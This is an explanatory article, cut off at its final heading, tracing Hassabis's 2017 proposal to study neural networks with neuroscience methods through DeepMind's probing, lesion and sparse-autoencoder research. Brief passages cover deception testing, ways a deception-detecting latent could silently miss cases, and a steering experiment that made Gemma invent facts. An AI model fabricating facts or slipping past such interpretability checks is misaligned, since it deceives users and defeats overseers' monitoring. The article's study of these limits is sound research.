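# "Virtual brain analytics": Hassabis's 2017 proposal and what DeepMind's interpretability research delivered

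## What the 2017 paper proposed

Virtual brain analytics means studying artificial neural networks with methods like those neuroscientists use on brains: recording from single cells, imaging whole regions, and observing what fails when a part is damaged. The name comes from a 2017 review by four researchers at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. Most researchers now call this work interpretability, the study of what an AI system represents and computes internally. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions.

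*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Hassabis, Dharshan Kumaran, Christopher Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick, appeared in the journal *Neuron* in July 2017. All four held university posts in neuroscience or psychology alongside their jobs at DeepMind. Most of the review concerns the brain as a source of ideas for AI. For instance, DeepMind's Atari-playing program DQN stores moments of past play and learns from them again later, a method the review traces to theories of how the hippocampus replays recent experience.

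The review discusses virtual brain analytics in three paragraphs near the end. They propose using methods from neuroscience to examine AI systems, whereas elsewhere the review draws on neuroscience for ideas about how to build them. The proposal was a small part of the argument, and *AI and Neuroscience* (Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick, 2017), a summary of the review published on DeepMind's website two weeks later, omits it.

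### Why a trained network is a black box

An artificial neural network consists of units loosely modeled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, commonly one that turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input (such as the brightness values of an image), each later layer receives the output of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the answer. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations change with each input.

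Nobody chooses the weights. A training procedure starts with random ones, compares the network's answers with the desired answers (or, in a game, looks at the score), and repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have done better. Someone who has the finished network can print out every number in it and still have no idea which ones matter for recognising a dog, or whether the network relies on the grass behind the dog instead. This is what Hassabis and colleagues mean when they call the products of AI research "black boxes".

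Two tools for working on this problem need defining, because so much later research relies on them. Ablation means switching off part of a network, usually by setting the activations of some units to zero or to their average value, and then measuring how performance changes. It shows whether performance depends on that part. A linear probe shows whether the activations carry information about some chosen property. The researcher collects one layer's activations for many inputs, marks each input as having the property or lacking it, and trains a simple classifier on the result:

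score = w·x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned number that shifts the threshold. The term w·x is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The probe detects the property when the score is positive. With activations x = (2, 0, 1), weights w = (1, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, the score is 2 + 0 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the probe classifies the input as having the property.

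A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use to produce its output, so a good probe result is weaker evidence than it may seem, and researchers often follow it with an intervention such as ablation. Hassabis and his co-authors do not mention linear probes, but they note that machine learning had transformed the analysis of brain scans. The classifiers that neuroscientists train on patterns of scanned brain activity are closely related to probes.

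### The borrowed tools

The review proposes that AI researchers should build "synthetic equivalents" of three neuroscience techniques (single-cell recording, neuroimaging and lesions) and names two more that researchers had already adapted for AI. It does not spell out how every technique corresponds to one in AI, but most of the correspondences are close to literal.

| Neuroscience tool | Use on a brain | Counterpart in a network |
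|---|---|---|
| Single-cell recording | An electrode picks up the firing of one neuron | Log one unit's activation over many inputs |
| Neuroimaging | A scanner shows activity across whole regions | Examine activations across a layer or the whole network |
| Lesion | Damage to a region reveals what depends on it | Ablation |
| Receptive-field mapping | Find the stimuli that make a neuron fire | Find the inputs that activate a unit, or generate them (activity maximisation) |
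| Dimensionality reduction | Summarise many neurons' activity in a few numbers | Do the same with many units' activations |

In activity maximisation, the researcher generates a picture that strongly activates a unit, whereas in receptive-field mapping they show the unit thousands of pictures and note which ones excite it. The simplest version starts from random noise, calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the unit's activation, makes those changes and repeats. The review describes a version in which a network learns to generate the images. The finished picture is a clue to what the unit responds to, though someone still has to decide what it depicts.

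A layer of 500 units produces 500 numbers for every input, and nobody can picture 500 dimensions. Dimensionality reduction compresses those numbers to two or three while preserving as much of their structure as it can. Each input can then be plotted as a point, and inputs that produce similar activations tend to appear near one another.

### Four claims to check

Short as it is, the proposal makes four claims that later work can bear out or not:

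- The tools will give insight into "the key drivers of successful learning", that is, into why some systems learn a task well.
- They will make AI systems more interpretable.
- AI researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists, because they know every component of the system they study and can manipulate any of them. The authors call this an "enviable scenario".
- As architectures become more complex, the practice will probably become "an increasingly integral part of the pipeline of algorithmic development".

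Almost any finding about a network's internals makes it a little more interpretable, so the claim about interpretability would be hard to get wrong. The forecast about the development pipeline could much more easily be wrong, because it requires the people who build new systems to run such analyses routinely and sometimes change a design because of them. The paper gives no date for this forecast.

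The paper also gave little evidence on learning. Its only directly relevant example is mathematical work on linearised networks, simplified networks that theorists can analyse exactly. According to the paper, this work produced principles that may help in training networks and in understanding why depth is useful. The work owes something to neuroscience, but it doesn't involve recording from units or lesioning them.

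The purpose throughout is better engineering. The three paragraphs don't mention safety, which Hassabis later gave as a reason for wanting the same tools.

"Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence" also says that it "remains difficult" to characterise complex architectures such as networks with external memory. Its example is DeepMind's differentiable neural computer, in which a network called the controller reads from and writes to a separate table of numbers, much as a person uses a notepad. The system could learn to find the shortest route through something like an underground railway map. The review does not explain why such systems are hard to analyse, but one likely reason is that what the controller does at any moment depends on what it wrote down many steps earlier. A recording of its activations at that moment would capture only part of the computation.

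### The microprocessor experiment

Hassabis and his co-authors urge AI researchers to take up these methods and add that the work needs "carefully designed hypothesis-driven experiments". They cite two papers for this. One of them, Jonas and Kording's *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), had come out six months earlier and is a more serious warning than the passing citation suggests. Jonas and Kording applied the standard analyses of neuroscience to a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely, and checked whether the results led to the explanation engineers already had.

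The machine was the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Hobbyists had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to run the original games in simulation. Jonas and Kording treated three games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as an animal's behaviours and simulated ten seconds of each. They could read the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment, a level of detail no neuroscientist has ever had for a brain.

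They also knew that a successful analysis would recover at least some of the chip's hierarchy. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. The lesion made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two for 200, and stopped exactly one for 186. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to interpret the last group as specific to one game, as a neuroscientist might by calling similar cells *Donkey Kong* cells. The transistors implement simple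 functions such as addition, and one game's start-up happens to need a function that another's does not.

Recording from single transistors went no better. A few of them switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though none of the five shown in the paper has a direct role in setting it. In a brain, such a correlation would count as evidence that the cells help to process brightness. Averaging activity over patches of the chip, roughly as a brain scanner does, revealed region-specific rhythms like those in real brains, but they were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for inferring which region influences which correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator (the store that holds results of arithmetic), but for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

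Dimensionality reduction came closest to succeeding. Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six components and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some components matched the processor's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. These are real features of the chip, but they fall far short of explaining how it runs a program, and finding them this way required already having the list of signals.

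This bears on the claim that full access gives AI researchers an advantage. Jonas and Kording had full access to the microprocessor and could manipulate it however they liked, yet the standard methods still taught them far less than an engineering student learns from a textbook. By "ground truth", Hassabis and his co-authors meant knowledge of a network's components. Jonas and Kording also had a correct description of the microprocessor's algorithm, which they could check their results against. Researchers know a trained network's components equally well but have no such description, so if they find the equivalent of a *Donkey Kong* transistor, they can't check a textbook to discover the mistake.

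How far the lesson carries over is debatable. Jonas and Kording advise scepticism about generalising from processors to brains, and a network that learned its task differs from a chip that a small team designed by hand. Their experiment was also crude. They only watched the games boot, so every lesion tested many functions at once. They write that lesions would have been far more meaningful if they could also have controlled exactly which code the processor was running, and that knowing in advance that processors contain adders would have let them look for one. AI researchers can control what a network processes fairly easily, since they choose its inputs. But knowing what to look for requires a good hypothesis, which access to the network does not provide. The advantage that the 2017 review describes is therefore real, but it only helps researchers test explanations they have already thought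 of.

### Hassabis on the subject since

Hassabis was still using the phrase in 2024, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for *Demis Hassabis*. Patel asked whether researchers could find the part of a language model that improves at both language and code when the model trains on code. Hassabis replied that analysis techniques were not yet sophisticated enough and that mechanistic analysis of what these systems represent needed a lot more research. "I sometimes like to call it virtual brain analytics," he said, and he compared it, as in 2017, to brain scanning and single-cell recording. He also praised the work of Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability at the rival company Anthropic, and said he encouraged his friends in computational neuroscience to apply their skills to large models.

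By then the purpose had widened. Asked how one might align a system smarter than a human, Hassabis listed several ideas, including analysing a model's concepts and representations so that they might become less alien and people could keep track of what the system knows. He also imagined an approach that needs no recording, in which a system could explain its reasoning as a chess grandmaster explains a move to a weaker player. That works only if the system reports honestly, so he singled out deception as a trait to test for. He apparently did not think of interpretability as DeepMind's strength. When Patel observed that Anthropic had specialised in it and asked where DeepMind might have an edge in safety research, Hassabis talked about learning from human feedback, automated testing, simulations and Google's cybersecurity expertise.

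He returned to the subject on 20 April 2026, at the San Francisco conference that the venture capital firm Sequoia describes in *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). The interviewer asked whether AI would give rise to new sciences, as the Industrial Revolution gave rise to thermodynamics. According to ChainCatcher's *Sequoia Interview with Hassabis* (2026), he answered that the study of AI systems would grow into an engineering science, that these systems would eventually rival the brain in complexity, and that mechanistic interpretability was only a small beginning. ChainCatcher's English text seems to have been translated more than once, so it is a better guide to the gist than to his exact words. By this account, nine years after the review, Hassabis still described a mature science of AI systems as a future development.

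In a conversation at Stanford's business school, which McDowell (2026) published in June, Hassabis called AI a scientific object "worthy of study itself" and "almost a new field". He said even leading scientists would not agree on a short list of the checks that AI systems need, partly because "the pace of the progress is running ahead of the understanding of it". He attributed that gap to the race between companies, including his own.

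## Early experiments on small networks and game-playing systems

Matthew Botvinick, one of the review's four authors, helped run a lesion study on artificial networks within a year of its publication. The study, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), examined why some trained networks generalise, or do well on new examples, while others do well only on the examples they trained on.

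### Deleting units one after another

The researchers first forced networks to memorise by shuffling the labels on some or all of the training images, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". Nothing in a picture predicts its shuffled label, so a network can get the label right only by storing that particular case. After training, these networks scored close to 100% on their training images, as did networks trained on the true labels.

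Morcos and colleagues then lesioned the networks, deleting units in random order by fixing their activations at zero, and measured accuracy on the training images as more units were deleted. (In the image-processing networks, a "unit" was a whole feature map, one detector applied at every position in the image.) Every network's accuracy falls to chance once enough units are deleted, but the networks that had memorised shuffled labels generally got there sooner. Their accuracy also fell more when the researchers added random noise to all the units.

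Shuffled labels are an artificial condition, so the team also trained 200 networks of identical design on the true labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training data and the size of the training adjustments. The five that generalised best withstood deletions better than the five that generalised worst. The team's explanation, which they call a rough intuition, is that a network that stores cases separately uses more of its capacity than one that has found a pattern, so a random deletion is more likely to remove a part it uses.

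Of the 2017 claims, this work bears most directly on the one about what drives successful learning. Across 192 networks trained with 96 combinations of settings, robustness to deletion had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. When the researchers drew 48 combinations at random and chose the most robust, it was one of the five best 83% of the time, but the very best only 13% of the time. A developer could therefore choose good settings without setting aside any labelled images for testing. But this was a proof of principle on simple data, and the study did not change how DeepMind built a system or explain how any of these networks classifies images.

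The more awkward result for virtual brain analytics concerned units with an easily named preference, such as a unit that responds mainly to cats. Morcos and colleagues measured preference with an index adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

In this formula, a is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and b is its average activation for all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, while a unit that responds only to cats scores 1.

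Highly selective units were no more important to a network's performance than other units. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so deleting more selective units tended to do less harm, almost entirely because of the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, there was also no sign that selective units were more important. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying selective units may be misleading, as may activity maximisation, one of the tools that the 2017 review recommends.

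The result shows that a unit's nameable preference is a poor guide to its overall importance, but it doesn't show that such units do nothing. The study measured selectivity for whole classes, and the paper acknowledges that units selective for simpler features, such as an edge or a texture, might behave differently. It also measured damage as an average over all classes. ImageNet networks commonly distinguish a thousand classes, so deleting a unit that matters a great deal for one of them would barely change that average. And if several units carry the same information, deleting any one of them will look harmless.

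### Recording from a virtual rat

The most literal trial of recording and imaging used a simulated animal. In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019), a collaboration between DeepMind and Harvard, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues built a rat's body in a physics simulator from measurements of laboratory rats. It had 38 controllable degrees of freedom, touch sensors in its paws and a low-resolution camera on its head. They trained a single network to control this body in four tasks: jumping gaps in a corridor, foraging in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and tapping a ball twice with a forepaw, 800 milliseconds apart. The network received no signal identifying the task, so it had to infer the task from the camera image.

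The network had two main parts. The "core" combined vision and body sense and was trained to predict future reward. The "policy" layers used the core's output to produce movements. The researchers recorded the activity of every unit in both parts during 25 trials of each task, along with the sensory inputs, joint angles, forces and movements.

To find out what each layer encoded, Merel and colleagues sorted the animal's behaviour into 50 clusters and averaged each layer's activity within each cluster. They then used representational similarity analysis, a standard method in brain research, to check whether physically similar movements produced similar activity. Activity in the core typically rose and fell over one to ten seconds and differed sharply from task to task. Activity in the policy layers changed within fractions of a second, tracked quick movements more closely, and stayed fairly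 similar when the same movement occurred in different tasks. During the double tap, units peaked one after another throughout the interval between the taps. The researchers inferred that the core supplies the context and the policy layers reuse a shared set of movements to suit it.

To test this, they held 64 units of the final policy layer at their average activity, which disrupted a spinning jump that the animal used to reach the ball. When they silenced core units whose activity also varied with the jump, the animal still jumped but sometimes missed its target. They could also sometimes trigger a spin by overwriting a layer's state with activity recorded during a natural spin, and this worked more reliably in layers nearer the output.

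This study explained a behaviour, at least in outline, and backed the explanation with interventions. Merel and colleagues presented it as a reply to Jonas and Kording's microprocessor experiment. They argued that neuroscience's methods had failed on the chip partly because those methods were designed for brains, and that a network that controls a body is a fairer subject. They also knew what training had pushed each part of the network to do, so they could check their analysis against it, and the analysis recovered it.

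That is encouraging, but the test was easier than the one on the chip. The designers had built in the division between core and policy. Each layer had 128 units, so the lesion that stopped the jump removed half of the last layer before the output, and it would have been surprising if movement had survived intact. The silencing tests covered one task in two trained networks. The researchers recovered the division of labour but did not work out how the policy layers compute a jump.

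In a later collaboration, *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024), Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues, including Botvinick, trained such a network to imitate freely moving rats. They compared its activity with recordings from the rats' motor cortex and striatum, a deeper region involved in movement. In 2025 Aldarondo and colleagues corrected a software bug that had wrongly excluded many of the recorded cells, and reported that their findings still held.

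### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Like the rat's network, DeepMind's AlphaZero was strange, but it also played chess far better than any person. It learned by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. Its network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the result, and a separate search procedure uses these to explore how the game might continue. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) studied the network without the search procedure. Hassabis and the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik were co-authors.

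The researchers defined a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number. A simple one gives 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for features such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), and the researchers wrote 116 more. For each concept, they trained a linear probe at each of the network's 20 layers, and repeated this for versions of the network saved at many points during a million training steps. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. For concepts with a range of values, a score of 1 meant perfect prediction and 0 meant no better than guessing the average every time.

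The design had sensible controls. The team ran the same probes on the raw board and on the untrained network. Many concepts scored poorly there, so the later gains must have come from what the network learned. The team also trained probes to predict random numbers, and these scored zero.

Many concepts became readable quite suddenly, at around 32,000 training steps. After 64,000 steps, a probe could predict Stockfish's overall assessment of a position with a score above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. Another could detect whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move, so the network was representing some consequences of the opponent's replies before any search.

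As a different kind of check, McGrath and colleagues gave Kramnik 100 games between each pair of successive versions of AlphaZero before he had seen any of the measurements, according to a longer preprint of the study. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of what the pieces were worth, that the version at 32,000 steps had a solid one, and that the next big improvement was in king safety. The team had separately calculated which concepts best predicted the network's evaluation of a position. The count of pieces came first, at 16,000 steps, followed by king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. The agreement is good evidence of the order in which AlphaZero learned these concepts, but not of what caused the learning.

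### Finding information and showing that the network uses it

A probe measures how easily information about a concept, such as king safety, can be read from a layer of AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues warn at some length that a high probe score does not prove that AlphaZero thinks about the concept. The board already contains all the information about a position, so no layer can add information about whether the king is safe, but a layer can rearrange the information until a weighted sum can pick it out. The preprint compares this to an encrypted picture, which contains the same information as the original but is much harder to read.

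Information that a probe can read from the network may still play no part in its choice of move. The network might also be computing something that only correlates with the human concept, and testing the probe on new positions wouldn't reveal this if the correlation holds there too. Researchers usually address such problems by changing one thing and observing the result, but this is difficult in chess. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, for example, moving the queen out of danger would also put the king in check and alter several other concepts. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem, but it may put the network into a state that never occurred in training, and its output may then be meaningless.

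Some of the virtual rat's core units varied reliably with its spinning jump, so a recording would have linked them to the movement, but the rat still jumped when the researchers silenced them. Recording units and silencing them can therefore lead to different conclusions. The AlphaZero study located information but included no comparable silencing test, and its researchers state in the published version that methods of this kind show correlation, not causation.

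Some concepts, many of them about pawns, also never became readable to the probes. The score for Stockfish's measure of threats peaked in the early layers and then dropped, either because the network no longer used the information or because it had put it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found a similar decline in another chess network, one of grandmaster strength, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). Their probes detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. If the layers nearest the output are the least readable in human terms, a list of human concepts will leave out some of what makes these systems strong.

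### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Hassabis and several of the same colleagues also worked on *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev et al., 2025). They tried to extract concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, without naming them in advance.

They started from the search. In a given position, AlphaZero explores many sequences of moves and settles on one. The researchers paired the preferred sequence with an inferior one and looked for a list of weights v that met this condition at each step:

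v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

Here z⁺ stands for a layer's activations along the preferred sequence and z⁻ for those along the inferior one. Many lists of weights would satisfy the inequality, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest total size, which tends to leave most weights at zero. The chosen weights may represent what the better plan has more of. The researchers also reversed the inequality to cover plans meant to avoid something, and skipped pairs that AlphaZero rated about equal.

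The researchers then filtered the candidates for teachability and novelty. They trained another AI system on positions that exemplified a candidate and kept the candidate if that system improved. They also compared the activations produced by AlphaZero's games with those produced by grandmasters' games, and kept candidates that contained information specific to AlphaZero's games.

In one surviving example, White's queen and rooks are massed near a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and regroups on the other side of the board, a slow plan that gives Black time to respond but is the only one that keeps White's advantage. The researchers say such concepts are hard to name without oversimplifying them, so they taught them by example. Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions,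 tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts and then studied AlphaZero's moves.

After the teaching, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often. The paper claims only that the results "suggest an improvement", and four participants are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. Because the study compared the same people before and after the teaching, it also can't fully separate learning a concept from getting used to this kind of puzzle. The study measured agreement with AlphaZero on selected positions, not whether the grandmasters went on to win more games.

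Even so, this result is stronger than a probe score in one respect, because another player, human or machine, could apparently use the extracted information. It doesn't establish how AlphaZero itself uses that information, and the study was meant to improve human chess players rather than the program's design.

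## Gemma Scope: recording concepts inside language models

McGrath and colleagues needed a formula for king safety before they could probe AlphaZero for it. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one, and the concepts that help it do so range from French grammar to the plots of films. Nobody could write a formula for every concept such a model might represent, so researchers wanted a method that finds concepts without starting from a list.

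Recording what activates each unit doesn't work well, because a single unit can respond to several unrelated things. In a small language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, one unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call this polysemanticity, and their leading explanation for it is superposition. On this view, a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activation across many units. A layer with 1,000 units has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Since any one passage involves only a few concepts, the network can use these slightly overlapping directions to represent many more concepts than it has units. Each unit then contributes to many unrelated concepts.

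### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item, called a latent, ideally stands for one recognisable concept. An SAE does the reverse of dimensionality reduction. One layer of Google's small Gemma 2 2B model has 2,304 activations per token, and SAEs for it have between about 16,000 and a million latents.

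The encoder takes a list of activations x and gives every latent a score:

z = W_enc·x + b_enc

A function called JumpReLU then compares each score with a threshold θ. It leaves a score above the threshold unchanged and sets any other score to zero:

f = z if z > θ, otherwise 0

The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its value in f and adds up the results to reconstruct the activations:

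x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights and thresholds to reduce a loss with two parts, the squared reconstruction error and a penalty λ for every active latent:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder scores each latent like a linear probe, with the latent's direction as the weights and no b term. For the activation (1.2, 1.6), the scores are 1.2, 1.6 and 0.72 + 1.28 = 2.0.

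With a threshold of 1.8, only the third latent fires. The decoder produces 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which matches the input exactly, so the loss is λ. With a threshold of 0.5, all three fire and the decoder produces (1.2, 0) + (0, 1.6) + (1.2, 1.6) = (2.4, 3.2). This is too large by 1.2 and 1.6, so the squared error is 1.44 + 2.56 = 4 and the loss is 4 + 3λ. The first two latents alone would also give an exact match, but the loss would be 2λ, so training favors the single latent.

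A real SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent. After training, researchers look up the passages that activate a latent most strongly and try to describe what they have in common. This is receptive-field mapping applied to latents instead of neurons.

### From the visual cortex to DeepMind

The idea came from neuroscience, though not from the 2017 review. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field tried to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges at particular positions and angles. They trained a model to rebuild patches of nature photographs from as few dictionary items as possible, and the items it learned resembled the edges those cells respond to. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2024) cites the pair's 1997 follow-up as the source for dictionary learning, the general technique that includes SAEs.

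In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used an SAE to break down a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 latents, including one for DNA sequences and one for legal language. In a 2024 progress update, DeepMind's interpretability team said that Anthropic's monthly updates had inspired their own, described their attempts to replicate several of Anthropic's training techniques, and named scaling SAEs to larger models as a main goal. The 2023 paper is the most likely reason they took up this work, though they didn't say so outright.

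There seems to be no public evidence that the 2017 review led to this programme. None of the review's four authors co-wrote either Gemma Scope paper, and the second paper doesn't cite the review. Hassabis ran the company throughout and may have encouraged the work, but that is a guess.

Kumaran, one of the four, later worked with Conmy, a Gemma Scope researcher, and other colleagues on *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026). They had Gemma 3 27B rate its confidence in answers to trivia questions, to find out whether it computes its confidence when prompted or has already done so by the end of the answer. They copied the activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer and pasted them into the same place after a high-confidence one. The model then reported lower confidence, even though the question and answer were unchanged.

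When they stopped the model from attending to the question and answer while it produced its rating, little changed. They concluded that the model stores an estimate at the line break and retrieves it later. As with the virtual rat, recording and intervening sometimes gave different results, since linear probes could also detect confidence at positions where interventions had no effect. The study is close to what the 2017 review proposed, and even borrows its research question from the neuroscience of decisions, but its main experiments don't use SAEs.

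### The two releases

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, so anyone can record their activations. Training SAEs for them takes a lot of computing, so in *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released SAEs that outside researchers could use instead of training their own. These covered every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and a few layers of the 27-billion one. The main release contained more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity, and more than 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap. The project used over a fifth of the computing needed to train GPT-3, and the stored activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk.

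Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, published on 19 December 2025, announced a much larger set of tools for Gemma 3. Gemma 3 comes in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each with a basic and a chat version, and the tools cover every layer of all ten models. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first Gemma Scope, and trained over a trillion parameters. The ten models combined have fewer than 90 billion, less than a tenth as many.

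InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* (2026) wrongly describes the tools as made for Gemini 3, then Google's flagship commercial model. Google's documentation page, *Gemma Scope*, specifies Gemma 3. The mistake matters because researchers fit each SAE to one model's activations, and outsiders have no access to Gemini's.

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a model but doesn't show how the model computed them. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds transcoders. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. A transcoder learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, using a few active latents. If researchers hold the attention pattern fixed, they can calculate the direct effect of one transcoder latent on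 another in a later layer with a simple multiplication. They can then draw a graph of which latents contributed to a particular answer.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers together, to handle concepts that are spread over them. Separate SAEs on four layers might find such a concept four times or miss part of it each time. The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 cover four layers, at roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. The two smallest model sizes also have cross-layer transcoders, which apply the same idea to the computations of all the MLPs.

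*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, from a Google DeepMind team, recommends SAEs for finding concepts linked to a behaviour and transcoders for tracing computations, though the team had already made basic research on such tools a lower priority. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) is one study that has since used them.

### Latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando and Obeso, working with two of Gemma Scope's creators, used its first version to study why language models sometimes invent facts about things they know nothing about and sometimes decline to answer. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got everything wrong. They dropped the cases in between.

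They then compared how often each latent fired on known and unknown names. The latents that best separated the two worked across all four categories and were in the middle layers. One fired on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent "20 Angry Men".

To test whether these latents affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a latent's direction d to the activations of the chat version of the model, multiplied by a strength α:

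x_new = x + α·d

Adding the unknown-name direction made Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown items, and it could also make the model decline to answer about a famous player. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly and, in one example, led the model to make up facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. The additions were about twice the size of the activations themselves, so they could have disrupted the model in other ways. A lesion experiment, which removed the unknown-name direction from the model's weights, sharply reduced refusals. This is better evidence that the model normally uses this direction when it declines to answer.

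### No answer key

Lieberum and colleagues didn't assume that the dictionary lists the model's concepts, so they called its items "latents" and reserved "features" for the concepts that the model may really contain. Even with full access to the model, researchers can't check whether a dictionary is right, because they have no list of the true concepts to compare it with. DeepMind's researchers tried to solve this problem by training SAEs on small networks built from known programs, but ran into technical problems. Both Gemma Scope papers state that there is no consensus on how to measure the quality of an SAE.

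In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and found latents about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random network has learned no concepts, but its activations still depend on the text it receives. Some latents with plausible labels may therefore describe patterns in the text and reveal little about what the model has learned.

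Even a latent with an obvious meaning can miss cases. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined a Gemma Scope latent that seemed to detect words beginning with S. It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction included a component for "starts with S", so it had absorbed part of the general latent's function. When the researchers removed that component, switching off the "short" latent no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

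The sparsity penalty causes this, as the two-unit example shows. If (1, 0) stands for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for everything else about "short", the activation (1.2, 1.6) contains both. A single combined latent at (0.6, 0.8) can represent that activation with a smaller penalty than two separate latents. With the threshold at 1.8, the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate, even though "short" starts with S. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in a simple case where one concept always implies another, and they found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. They warn that absorption would be a particular problem for a latent meant to detect deception, because the latent might work on most examples but fail to activate on some for no obvious reason.

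Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, reduce the problem. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) showed how the problem grows with the size of the dictionary. In an SAE with 300 latents, trained on a model of children's stories, one latent fired on female words and names. In a version with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

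Their remedy is to train on several nested dictionaries at once and add up the errors:

loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over several sizes m

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, and a separate rule limits how many latents can be active. The early latents must also reconstruct the activations without the later ones, so they still have to represent "Lily" even if a later latent is specific to it. As a result, they tend to remain general. This method reduced absorption considerably but made reconstruction slightly less accurate. Gemma Scope 2 uses a version of it, although McDougall and colleagues still list as an open question whether it stops broad concepts from splitting into narrow ones.

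### The 2026 sanity checks

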